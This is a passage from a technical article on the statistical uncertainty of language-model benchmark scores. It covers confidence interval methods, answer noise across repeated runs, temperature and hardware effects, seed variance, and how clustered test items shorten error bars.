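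The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below the nominal level, but the interval is wider. For 27 right answers out of 30, it is about 24 points wide and the Wilson interval about 22. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless that guarantee is required. An evaluator who wants to certify that a model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, for example, may prefer a wider interval to one whose coverage is occasionally too low.

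### How many items are enough?

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is adequate when a benchmark has thousands of items. For the model from the first example, with 400 right answers out of 500, the standard interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5% and the Wilson interval from 76.3% to 83.3%. With 2,000 items and the same score, the ends of the two intervals differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

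It is harder to say how large a test must be. Many textbooks give a rule of thumb, such as at least five expected right answers and five expected wrong ones. Brown and colleagues tested these rules by calculating exact coverage for many combinations of test size and true accuracy, and found that coverage does not rise steadily with the number of items. If the true accuracy is 50%, a standard 95% interval covers it 95.1% of the time with 17 items but only 91.9% of the time with 40. If the true accuracy is 20%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 items and 92.8% with 98.

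Coverage can also differ sharply between nearly identical accuracies. With 100 items, it is 95.2% for a model that is right 89.4% of the time and 91.1% for one that is right 89.3% of the time. The difference arises because a model that gets 94 items right receives an interval that starts at about 89.35%, which includes the first accuracy but not the second. Models with an accuracy near 89% get exactly 94 right in about 4% of tests, so coverage drops by about that much.

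The jumps in coverage are largest when the true score is near 0% or 100%. The paper's most striking example is an event with a probability of 0.5%, such as an error by a model that is right 99.5% of the time. For such a model, the standard interval's coverage rises slowly to 94.5% as the test grows to 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592 items.

This happens because the interval for a test with exactly one wrong answer extends down to 2.96/n below 100%, where n is the number of items. With 591 items the interval just includes 99.5%, and with 592 it just misses. About 15% of tests have exactly one wrong answer, and at 592 items the interval misses the true accuracy on all of them. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 items, then falls to 85.2% at 954. It still drops to 89.8% at 1,876 items.

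The number of items is therefore a poor guide on its own. For a strong model, what matters most is how many wrong answers to expect, and for a weak one, how many right answers. These are the lowest coverages that Brown and colleagues give for very large tests:

| Expected number of the rarer answer | Standard interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| 10 or more | 90.5% | 93.8% |

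A model that is right 90% of the time is expected to make ten mistakes on 100 items, while a model that is right 99% of the time is expected to make ten only over 1,000 items. Evaluators cannot check directly whether a benchmark meets the textbook rule for expected counts, because those counts depend on the true accuracy they are trying to estimate.

Raising the confidence level does not avoid the problem. Brown and colleagues found that the standard 99% interval for a 20-item test has an average coverage of only 88.3%. With 45 or fewer items, its coverage is below 99% at every true accuracy.

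Any ordinary interval for a proportion, including the Wilson interval, has some unavoidable jumps in coverage because the number of right answers is a whole number. But the Wilson interval's coverage varies around 95% over most of the range, whereas the standard interval's is mostly below 95%. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for tests of up to 40 items. For larger tests, they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval because it performs about as well and is easier to explain.

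Bowyer and colleagues choose not to name a test size above which the normal approximation is safe. They argue that the threshold would depend too much on circumstances, and that evaluators don't need one because the better methods do no worse on large tests and take a line or two of code. This seems right for single scores. The standard interval's advantages are that it is well known and can be computed by hand, but these are weak reasons to prefer it when software does the calculation.

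### Scores that are not simple averages

Some benchmarks report an F1 score, which needs a different kind of interval. F1 is used for tasks where a model has to find particular cases, such as toxic comments among ordinary ones. It combines recall with precision, the share of the flagged cases that are real. With TP for the cases that the model correctly flags, FP for its false alarms and FN for the cases it misses,

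F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN).

This is not an average of item scores, because the denominator also varies from test to test, and the Wilson formula does not apply. The usual approximation, called the delta method, treats the formula as a straight line near the observed result. Bowyer and colleagues derive the SE that follows from it:

SE = √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2 × TP + FP + FN)).

This formula leaves out the cases a model correctly ignores, so the score may depend on far fewer cases than the test contains. Suppose 10 of 100 comments are toxic, and a model finds nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless comment. Its accuracy is 98%, with a standard SE of 1.4 points. Its F1 score is 90%, with an SE of 7.0 points, and the standard 95% interval runs from 76% to an impossible 104%.

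In their F1 simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true proportions of the four possible outcomes (correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases) from a uniform prior. The Bayesian method starts from the same prior, updates it with the observed counts, draws many sets of proportions from the posterior and computes F1 for each set. The middle 95% of these values is the credible interval. Its coverage stayed close to the nominal level, while the bootstrap's was consistently too low. Using the same prior as the simulation gave the Bayesian method an advantage, as it did for simple accuracy.

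Anglin's simulation of F1 fixed the true precision and recall at values from 50% to 95% instead of drawing them from a prior. It made 10% of the texts positive and simulated 1,000 tests for each combination of these values and test size. With 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 texts it was still often below 95%. Adding one invented text to each of the four outcomes before resampling brought coverage to 95% in almost all conditions, so researchers who prefer the bootstrap can still use it for F1 scores if they add these four texts.

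## How much does a score move when the same test is run again?

In the calculations for independent questions, the model attempted each item once. If evaluators run the same test again, the score usually changes. Researchers often call this change "seed variance", but they use the name for three different experiments.

Evaluators usually rerun a test by asking the same model for a fresh set of answers. They may also keep the model and the questions but switch to other hardware or software, which can change the answers even at settings that should remove all randomness. Developers may also retrain with a new seed, which produces a different model, and test that model. Only the noise in fresh answers counts as error for the fixed-items target. Differences caused by hardware or software matter for the settings target, and differences between retrained models matter for the recipe target.

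### Item variance and answer noise

Suppose a model solves a given item with probability x. One attempt scores 1 or 0, with mean x and variance x(1 − x). This variance is zero for items that the model always solves or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 for items that it solves half the time. By the law of total variance, the split into item differences and answer noise is then:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)].

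Let μ be the mean of x over all items. Then Var(x) = E[x²] − μ² and E[x(1 − x)] = μ − E[x²], which add up to μ(1 − μ). So the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), works for the item population even though it doesn't separate the two terms.

If the model answers each item K times and evaluators average the K scores, the answer noise shrinks by a factor of K, while the differences between items stay the same. This gives Miller's formula:

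SE = √((Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K) / n).

Miller works through an example in which x, the probability of a correct answer, is uniform between 0 and 1 across items. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the average answer variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so answer noise makes up two thirds of the variance of a single answer. Averaging K answers per item multiplies the single-answer variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by 5/9. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items, so the error bar can shrink by at most 42%.

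Adding a new item reduces the variance more than collecting another answer to an old item. If the total number of answers is fixed at M, with K answers per item, then n is M/K and the variance is (K × Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]) / M, which is smallest when K is 1. Evaluators collect several answers per item mainly because a benchmark has a fixed list of items and new ones are expensive to write.

Repeating a test reduces the standard error (SE) more for some models and tests than for others. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) had four open models answer every question in four benchmarks 50 times. Ministral 8B scored about 51% on MuSR, a set of 756 multi-step reasoning problems. Its SE was 0.9 points with 50 answers per question and would have been 1.8 with one, so repetition removed about three quarters of the variance. For Llama 3.1 70B on the 12,187 questions of MMLU-Pro, a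 harder version of MMLU, repetition reduced the SE only from 0.44 to 0.40 points, removing about a sixth of the variance.

On some multiple-choice tests, evaluators can remove answer noise without rerunning the test. If the model gives its choice in the first token (a word or piece of a word), they can score each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Miller recommends this where possible, but it does not work for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

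### Two wrong ways to use repeated runs

Evaluators who run a test several times often compute the error bar from the spread of the run scores, which reflects only the randomness in the model's answers. This bar is too short if the score is meant to measure general ability, because it omits the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Extra runs make its coverage worse, since they shrink the bar without reducing that variance.

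The opposite mistake is to pool the answers, for example by treating 16 answers to each of 500 items as 8,000 independent answers. Answers to the same item share its difficulty, so 16 of them contain less information about general ability than answers to 16 different items.

For Miller's uniform example, the rule for bars that are too short gives these coverages of the item-population target:

| Answers per item | Variance, relative to one answer | Bar from run-to-run variance only | Bar from pooled answers |
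|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 89% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 83% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 74% | 83% |
| 6 | 0.44 | 67% | 77% |
| 16 | 0.38 | 49% | 58% |

With one answer per item, answer noise is two thirds of the variance, so the run-to-run bar is √(2/3) = 0.82 times the proper length. With 16 answers per item, answer noise is one ninth of the variance, and the bar is a third of the proper length. The pooled bar is too short for the item population but too long for the fixed items. In this example, it covers the true score on the fixed items about 98% of the time, regardless of the number of answers per item.

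The problem with run-to-run bars is clearest for models that answer almost the same way every time. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tested models at temperature 0 on footage from fixed cameras. Over three runs, one model's score for verifying events had a standard deviation of 0.31 points. The 95% interval from resampling the 163 items was ±7.6 points, or an SE of 3.9 points. A bar of ±1.96 × 0.31 points would cover the model's score on the population of items only about 12% of the time. Bhat and colleagues warn readers not to treat the spread between seeds as a confidence interval. Wang criticizes the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for computing its confidence intervals from answer noise alone.

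Run scores also give a less precise estimate of answer noise than item-level results do. Five runs give only five scores, while the item-level results show how often the model changed its answer on each item. Wang simulated 100 items with five answers each and a 50% chance of success on every item. The noise variance estimated from the five run scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from the item-level results.

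The item-level method does assume that the answers within a run are independent. Some results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this assumption can fail. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, they report a gap of 18.6 points between the best and worst of the 50 runs. Their standard errors imply answer noise of about 0.7 points in a single run, which would make the expected gap about 3 points. Something probably affected whole runs at once, such as a fault in the test setup. Checking the run scores against the item-level estimate is therefore worthwhile, even if that estimate is more precise.

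### Which bootstrap works with repeated answers?

A bootstrap with repeated answers can redraw the items, the answers or both. A simulation by Indeed compared these options for a model with 70% accuracy, and its results below are for five runs on each of 200 inputs. The last column applies the coverage rule, rather than the simulation, to a case in which 74% of the variance lies between inputs, as it does for the median model in the LeetCode data of Zhou and colleagues.

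| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage in the simulation | Width (points) | Coverage if 74% of variance is between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, keeping all five runs of each | 95.2% | 5.9 | 95% |
| Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 | 96% |
| Inputs, keeping one random run of each | 100.0% | 12.7 | 97% |

The best of these methods is to redraw the inputs and keep all five runs for each. Redrawing the runs too counts much of the answer noise twice, because the five-run averages already differ between inputs partly by chance. Keeping only one random run gives an interval for a single-run score, but the reported score is an average over five runs.

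Indeed did not test pooling, but pooling would have looked nearly harmless in its simulation, where only 2.5% of the variance was between inputs. By the rule, an interval from 1,000 pooled answers would have covered the true accuracy about 94% of the time. If 74% of the variance had been between inputs, coverage would have been about 67%, similar to that in the simulation by Zhou and colleagues.

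Evaluators who only need an interval for a mean score can skip the bootstrap. They can average the scores of the answers to each item and compute the usual SE from the n averages, as Miller recommends. In Indeed's simulation, this simpler interval had 94.7% coverage and almost exactly the same width as the best bootstrap interval.

### How large is the answer noise in practice?

On small tests, scores often vary between runs by more than the improvements that researchers report. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open reasoning models 20 times each on three sets of math problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs and describe the variation as most severe on AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have 30 and 40 problems.

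The upper end of that range, 15 points, is too high for a standard deviation if the answers are independent. On 30 right-or-wrong items, the standard deviation is largest when the model has an even chance on every item, and even then it is only √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 15 points may instead be the gap between a model's best and worst runs. The paper's main results average ten runs per model on AIME'24, and none of the standard deviations on that test exceeds 8.9 points.

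Even so, the noise was large enough to undermine several published results. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the versions trained this way and found that most showed no meaningful gain over the original. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

Averaging ten runs makes a model's score on the 30 AIME'24 problems much more precise, but it only slightly improves the estimate of how well the model does on competition math in general. The original model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error for those 30 problems from 4.8 points to 1.5. The standard error for competition math in general only falls from about 8.3 points to 6.9.

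Coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, also score differently from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model uses tools) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

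The share of variance due to answer noise differed widely between these agents. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The binomial formula gives a total SE of 2.1 points for one run, so answer noise made up about half the variance. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% on the other scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs and a total SE of 2.2 points, so answer noise made up about a quarter. If evaluators used the run-to-run standard deviation as the SE of a single run, their 95% bars would cover the item-population score about 83% of the time for DeepSWE-preview and 68% for Devstral-2.

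Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarizes their calculation that, on the same 500 tasks, researchers need about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Some leaderboards now require repeated trials. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

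Newer agents show similar variation. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, reports three rounds for each of eight agents. Each agent's standard deviation across rounds was between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The top agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, but its lead was large enough that it came first in every round.

Only some items contribute to this noise. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same agent on 32 test cases five times. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. All the pass-or-fail variation came from those 16 cases, as the formula x(1 − x) predicts. If the agent improves until it always passes them, the answer noise will disappear, but the score will still depend on which cases were chosen.

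### Why temperature 0 does not solve the problem

Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, its answer can change from run to run. Computers round each step of their arithmetic, so the result depends slightly on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. That order can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

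Scores vary substantially between runs even at temperature 0. In the Bjarnason study, no combination of model and scaffold varied less at temperature 0 than at its normal setting. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development agents, compared an agent working alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user, who stepped in only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts were therefore exact repetitions, all run at temperature 0, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail.

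Half the flip rate between two runs estimates the average answer variance. If a model answers an item correctly with probability x, two attempts disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), which is twice the variance of one answer. Here the estimated variance is 0.058, so the score on these fixed tasks has an SE of √(0.058/980), or about 0.8 points.

Miller has another objection to lowering the temperature, which would apply even if doing so made models perfectly repeatable. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it always gets the questions with a chance above 50% right and the others wrong. The answer noise disappears, but Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The SE is the same as for one answer per question at the normal temperature, but repeated answers can no longer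 reduce it.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. With real models, the score can rise or fall. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, on the same scaffold. Even if an interval around 20.4% were accurate for temperature 0, users could not rely on it to predict the score at the normal setting.

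### Differences between machines

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing systems with different graphics chips and memory. On AIME'24, the average score of OpenRS-1.5B differed by up to 8 points between systems, and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B by up to 6. Chance probably accounts for much of these gaps, which they attribute to hardware. If each average came from ten runs, the standard for this test in their study, its standard error was about 2 points. The highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even on identical machines, which is not far below the gap for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.

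The evidence is stronger for agents, whose tasks can fail because a program runs out of time or memory. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a post from Anthropic, reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Terminal-Bench's designers followed the post's method for version 4.0 by running the tasks with generous resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

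A shortage of memory lowers the agent's expected score on every run on the same machine. Averaging those runs reduces answer noise but not this effect, and the spread between them doesn't reveal it. An evaluator who wants to know how the agent would score on other machines has to test it on several of them, or at least report the memory limits.

### Retraining with a new seed

Few teams can afford to train the same large model repeatedly, so measurements like those in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) are rare. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed for the starting weights. They tested the models on 13 benchmarks at 21 points during training.

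They conclude that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model. But their table compares the standard deviation between seeds with the half-width of the interval, which is 1.96 SE. Dividing the half-width by 1.96 makes the two comparable:

| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | SE from the choice of items (points) |
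|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |

On the first five benchmarks, changing the seed moved the score more than drawing new items would. If a new seed changed the result on each item independently, the standard deviation between seeds could not exceed the SE, for the same reason that answer noise cannot. This suggests that some seeds made a model better or worse on many items at once. Wang found a similar pattern in pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than expected by chance on Natural Questions, and less common on HellaSwag.

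The MMLU result needs some caution, because these models averaged 25.9% on a test where guessing gives 25%. When Madaan and colleagues had the models choose between the texts of the answers instead of the letters A to D, the mean rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation between seeds fell to 0.22 points, below the SE of 0.40. So the larger variation on the standard version may come more from how models that had not yet learned the format picked letters than from differences in what they knew.

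The ordinary error bar is still too short for comparing training recipes on standard MMLU. It would cover a recipe's expected score roughly 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how much of the variation between seeds is specific to these test questions.

Scores can vary much more when developers repeat fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They call this about twice the usual sampling error. But if the ±3.4 points they quote for that error is a 95% half-width, the SE is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 times as large.

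Three runs are too few to measure this ratio well. The paper's 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. If the standard deviation is 4.4 points, the ordinary error bar would cover the recipe's expected score about half the time. If it is 2.3 points, the bar would cover it about three quarters of the time. Both coverage figures assume roughly normal variation, but two of the runs had almost the same score and the third scored much lower. The requested final answer line was missing on 41% of items in the third run, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting may explain part of its low score.

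More seeds would settle the question, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not have the resources to run enough of them. They calculate that with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 training runs per recipe to reliably detect the largest difference they had seen, 6.3 points, and about 40 per recipe to detect a difference of 3.2 points.

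## How far does coverage fall when test questions share a source?

Benchmark items often come in groups, which statisticians call clusters. DROP and RACE-H, two reading tests, have several questions about each passage. MGSM repeats the same grade-school math problems in ten languages. GSM-Symbolic has many variants of each problem, made by changing the names and numbers in a template, and all the tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 Python code repositories. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so those errors are not independent evidence of how well it reads. The ordinary standard error treats every item as an independent draw, which makes the error bar too short if the target includes passages, problems or repositories outside the test.

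### How clusters enlarge the standard error

The drop in coverage depends on the number of items per cluster, m, and on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance in item scores that lies between clusters. ρ is 0 when scores within a cluster are no more alike than scores from different clusters, and 1 when a model gets the same score on every item in a cluster. ρ is also the correlation between the scores on two items from the same cluster, because the cluster average is all they have in common.

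Suppose a test has n items in clusters of m, and each item score has variance σ². The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances plus the covariances between all pairs of items, with each pair counted twice. Items from different clusters have zero covariance. Each item has m − 1 partners in its own cluster and a covariance of ρσ² with each of them, so the total has variance nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

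Var(score) = (σ² / n) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

The usual formula estimates only the first factor. The second is called the design effect, a term from survey research, where interviewers often sample several people from each neighborhood. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of items. The true SE is √(design effect) times the reported one, so the rule for bars that are too short gives

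coverage = 2 × Φ(1.96 / √(design effect)) − 1.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, made from 10 templates with 10 variants each, and an intraclass correlation of 0.74. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the 100 items give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. The true SE is 2.8 times the reported one, and an uncorrected 95% bar should cover the true score about 52% of the time. Writing more variants of each template would hardly help, because the effective number of items cannot exceed the number of templates divided by the intraclass correlation, which is 13.5 here.

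The effective number of items describes only the variance of the score. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using it in a binomial formula, as if the test really had 13 items, gives only a first approximation.

### Coverage on GSM-Symbolic

Qiu measured this effect with real answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open math model. The pool had 250 GSM-Symbolic templates at three difficulty levels, with 20 variants of each. The model attempted every problem 64 times at a temperature of 0.6. Qiu then simulated evaluations of 100 problems, each with the same mix of difficulty levels, and scored each problem by its average over 16 of the attempts. The target was the model's average over the whole pool, using all 64 attempts and the same mix of levels.

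Only the number of templates changed from one design to the next. For each design, Qiu drew 1,000 tests and counted how often the ordinary 95% interval contained the target. The design effects in this table use ρ = 0.74, which Qiu estimated from the templates of 15 original questions:

| Source of the 100 problems | Design effect | Effective items | Expected coverage | Standard deviation of scores (points) | Measured coverage |
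|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 1.0 | 100 | 95% | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 1.7 | 57 | 86% | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 4.0 | 25 | 68% | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 7.7 | 13 | 52% | 9.24 | 51% |

The scores became more than three times as variable, but the average interval width stayed between 13.4 and 13.8 points. The ordinary formula uses only the number of items and the spread of their scores, and neither changes much when the items come from fewer templates. An evaluator therefore couldn't detect the problem from the error bar alone.

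Measured coverage is higher than expected in the first two designs because those tests use a large part of the finite pool. A test with 10 templates uses only 4% of the pool, so its 51% coverage is a better guide to coverage on new templates than the 99% figure.

Anglin found a similar drop in a simulation of text classification where each person in the sample had written several texts. The classifier was right 90% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied from person to person (intraclass correlation of about 0.11). With about 30 texts per person, an interval that treated the texts as independent covered the true accuracy about 65% of the time, close to the 66% given by the formula. With about three texts per person, a bootstrap that ignored the grouping had about 92% coverage, which matches the formula. A small correlation can therefore lower coverage as much as a large one if the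 clusters are big enough.

The intraclass correlation ρ also depends on how many times the model attempts each problem. Qiu's 0.74 applies to scores averaged over 16 attempts, which contain little answer noise. This noise is independent from item to item, so it adds variance within templates and lowers ρ. The ordinary SE of about 3.4 points for 100 problems implies that the averaged scores have a variance of 0.116, of which about 0.086 is between templates. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of at most 0.25, so with one attempt per problem ρ could be as low as 0.34 (0.086/0.25), and expected coverage with 10 templates could be as high as 67%. Averaging over repeated attempts shortens the ordinary error bar without reducing the variance between templates, so it makes coverage worse.

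For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, Qiu estimated ρ at only 0.28, but concentrating the problems on 10 templates still raised the standard deviation from 2.3 to 5.7 points. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) that doesn't involve model scores, the same 1,000 rows of clustered data were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating a 95th percentile. A benchmark's effective number of items therefore depends on the statistic being estimated.

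### When shared sources do little harm

Results on tasks from the same code repository are much less uniform than results on questions from the same template. Qiu analyzed the public results of 129 coding systems on SWE-bench Verified, and for the median system, repositories explained only 3.4% of the variance between tasks. Qiu simulated tests of 40 tasks each and treated each system's score on all 500 tasks as its true score.

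When 40 tasks were drawn at random, the ordinary interval reached 95% coverage, and the scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the standard deviation rose to 9.0 points. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, coverage fell to 83%, close to the 80% that the formula gives for a correlation of 0.034.

This agreement is partly luck. Only three repositories have at least 40 tasks, and one of them, Sphinx, has just 44, so tests drawn from it are nearly identical and their scores vary less. Qiu also gave each eligible repository the same chance of selection regardless of size, which put the average score 3 to 4 points below the target. The 83% is therefore a better estimate for these three repositories than for single-repository tests in general.

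Spreading tasks evenly across repositories can work better than drawing them at random. With five tasks from each of eight repositories, the standard deviation was about 4% lower than with 40 random tasks. Only ten repositories had enough tasks for this design, so every test included eight of the ten, whereas a random draw sometimes takes too many tasks from one repository.

The 40 random tasks also included several from the same repository, yet coverage was 95%. Items are independent as long as evaluators draw them one at a time from the whole population, even if some share a source. Anglin found the same in a simulation that drew 1,200 texts individually from a population of 2,000 people. The sample had about 2.6 texts per person, but ordinary intervals covered the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Coverage falls when evaluators sample whole groups together, or when the target includes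 sources that had no chance of being in the test.

For the full SWE-bench Verified, the right error bar therefore depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If it is performance on similar tasks from the same 12 repositories, differences between repositories are not sampling error, and the ordinary bar is long enough. If it is performance on Python repositories in general, the benchmark is a sample of 12 clusters averaging 42 tasks each. At a within-repository correlation of 0.034, the design effect is 2.4, so the 500 tasks carry about as much information as 210 independent ones, and the ordinary bar covers the true score about 80% of the time. Coverage is lower still because the repositories differ greatly in size and the largest ones dominate the score.

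### Passages, translations and maintenance rules

Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered SE adds the covariances between items from the same passage or problem. The last column converts Miller's ratios into the coverage of an ordinary 95% bar:

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Implied coverage |
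|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 93% |

The conversion assumes that the clustered standard error is correct, that scores are roughly normal around the true value, and that the target is the average over new passages or problems. If the target were instead the average over new questions about the same DROP passages, differences between passages would not count as error, and the ordinary error bar would be too long.

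DROP has nearly 10,000 items, but its ordinary error bar would still miss the true score about half the time. Neither a bigger test nor the Wilson interval fixes this. Miller concludes that the intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow for reading tests like DROP.

The three ratios correspond to intraclass correlations of roughly 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. The DROP and RACE-H values are probably somewhat too high, because this calculation uses the average number of questions per passage, and variation in that number raises the design effect. RACE-H loses little coverage because it has only three or four questions per passage and they are weakly correlated. An evaluator can't predict such a small loss from the format alone, since DROP is also a reading test.

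Published values of ρ also need checking. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance for *DiagnosticIQ* from 118 expert rules, about 44 per rule. They report an average intraclass correlation of 0.896, a design effect of about 40 and about 130 effective items. If these figures were right, an ordinary 95% error bar would cover the true score 24% of the time.

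Other results from De Silva and colleagues imply a much lower correlation. If the correlation were 0.896, a model with 75% accuracy would get nearly all the questions right for most rules and nearly all wrong for the rest, so its accuracy would vary between rules with a standard deviation of at least 41 points. The average standard deviation they measured was 22 points, which gives a ρ of about 0.24 and a design effect of about 11 for a model with 75% accuracy. This design effect also fits their own intervals, which are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones when they treat each rule as one observation. If so, ordinary error bars cover the true score about 46% of the time, and the questions give about as much information as 500 independent ones.

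The reported 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average over its 44 questions, although the same figures give about 0.93 for that reliability. The design effect depends instead on the correlation between single questions.

### Clusters that nobody has labeled

Evaluators can only adjust for clusters they know about, and many benchmarks do not record which questions share a source. Test sets written by language models are especially likely to contain repeats. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) used 420 model-written questions without editing and reports redundancy of 38% among reasoning and logic questions, 23% among factual ones and 2% among creative ones. If every question in a test had one near-copy on which the model always got the same result, the design effect would be 2 and coverage would be about 83%.

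Even labeled benchmarks can have a second layer of clusters. The 250 GSM-Symbolic templates come from 100 original questions, because the same question often has a template at two or three difficulty levels. If Qiu's draws at each level were independent, a test with 100 templates would use about 71 different questions on average. Qiu first overlooked this layer when splitting the data into one part for estimating ρ and another for checking it, so most of the original questions ended up in both parts. Splitting by original question barely changed the estimate of ρ for single attempts but lowered the one for pass@16 from 0.42 to 0.28.

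Some researchers look for hidden clusters by checking which questions models tend to get right or wrong together. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) did this for four benchmarks in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, with 8 to 14 models on each. They shuffled each model's scores across the questions and compared the shuffled results with the real ones. On several measures, the real results were more similar from question to question than chance would produce.

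Shuffling also removes differences in difficulty, so this does not establish that the questions share sources. Two questions that are easy for every model will have similar results even if they have nothing else in common. Questions with similar wording had similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail, a news summarization test. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, similar results were instead linked to people's explanations of why a model had failed, such as an inability to add numbers. An evaluator who groups questions by wording could therefore miss groups of questions with related results.

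*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) deals with the difficulty problem by fitting a statistical model of skill and difficulty, then examining the correlations that remain between items. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, about 1% of item pairs had a remaining correlation above 0.20, probably because of shared templates or topics. The paper concludes that items are close to independent overall.

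But 1% of pairs can be enough to lower coverage. In Qiu's test with 50 templates and two variants of each, 1% of pairs share a template, and expected coverage falls to 86%. In a 1,000-item test, 1% of pairs gives each item about ten partners. If these formed real clusters with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 3 and coverage would be 74%. Some pairs will exceed the threshold by chance, so the true effect is probably smaller.

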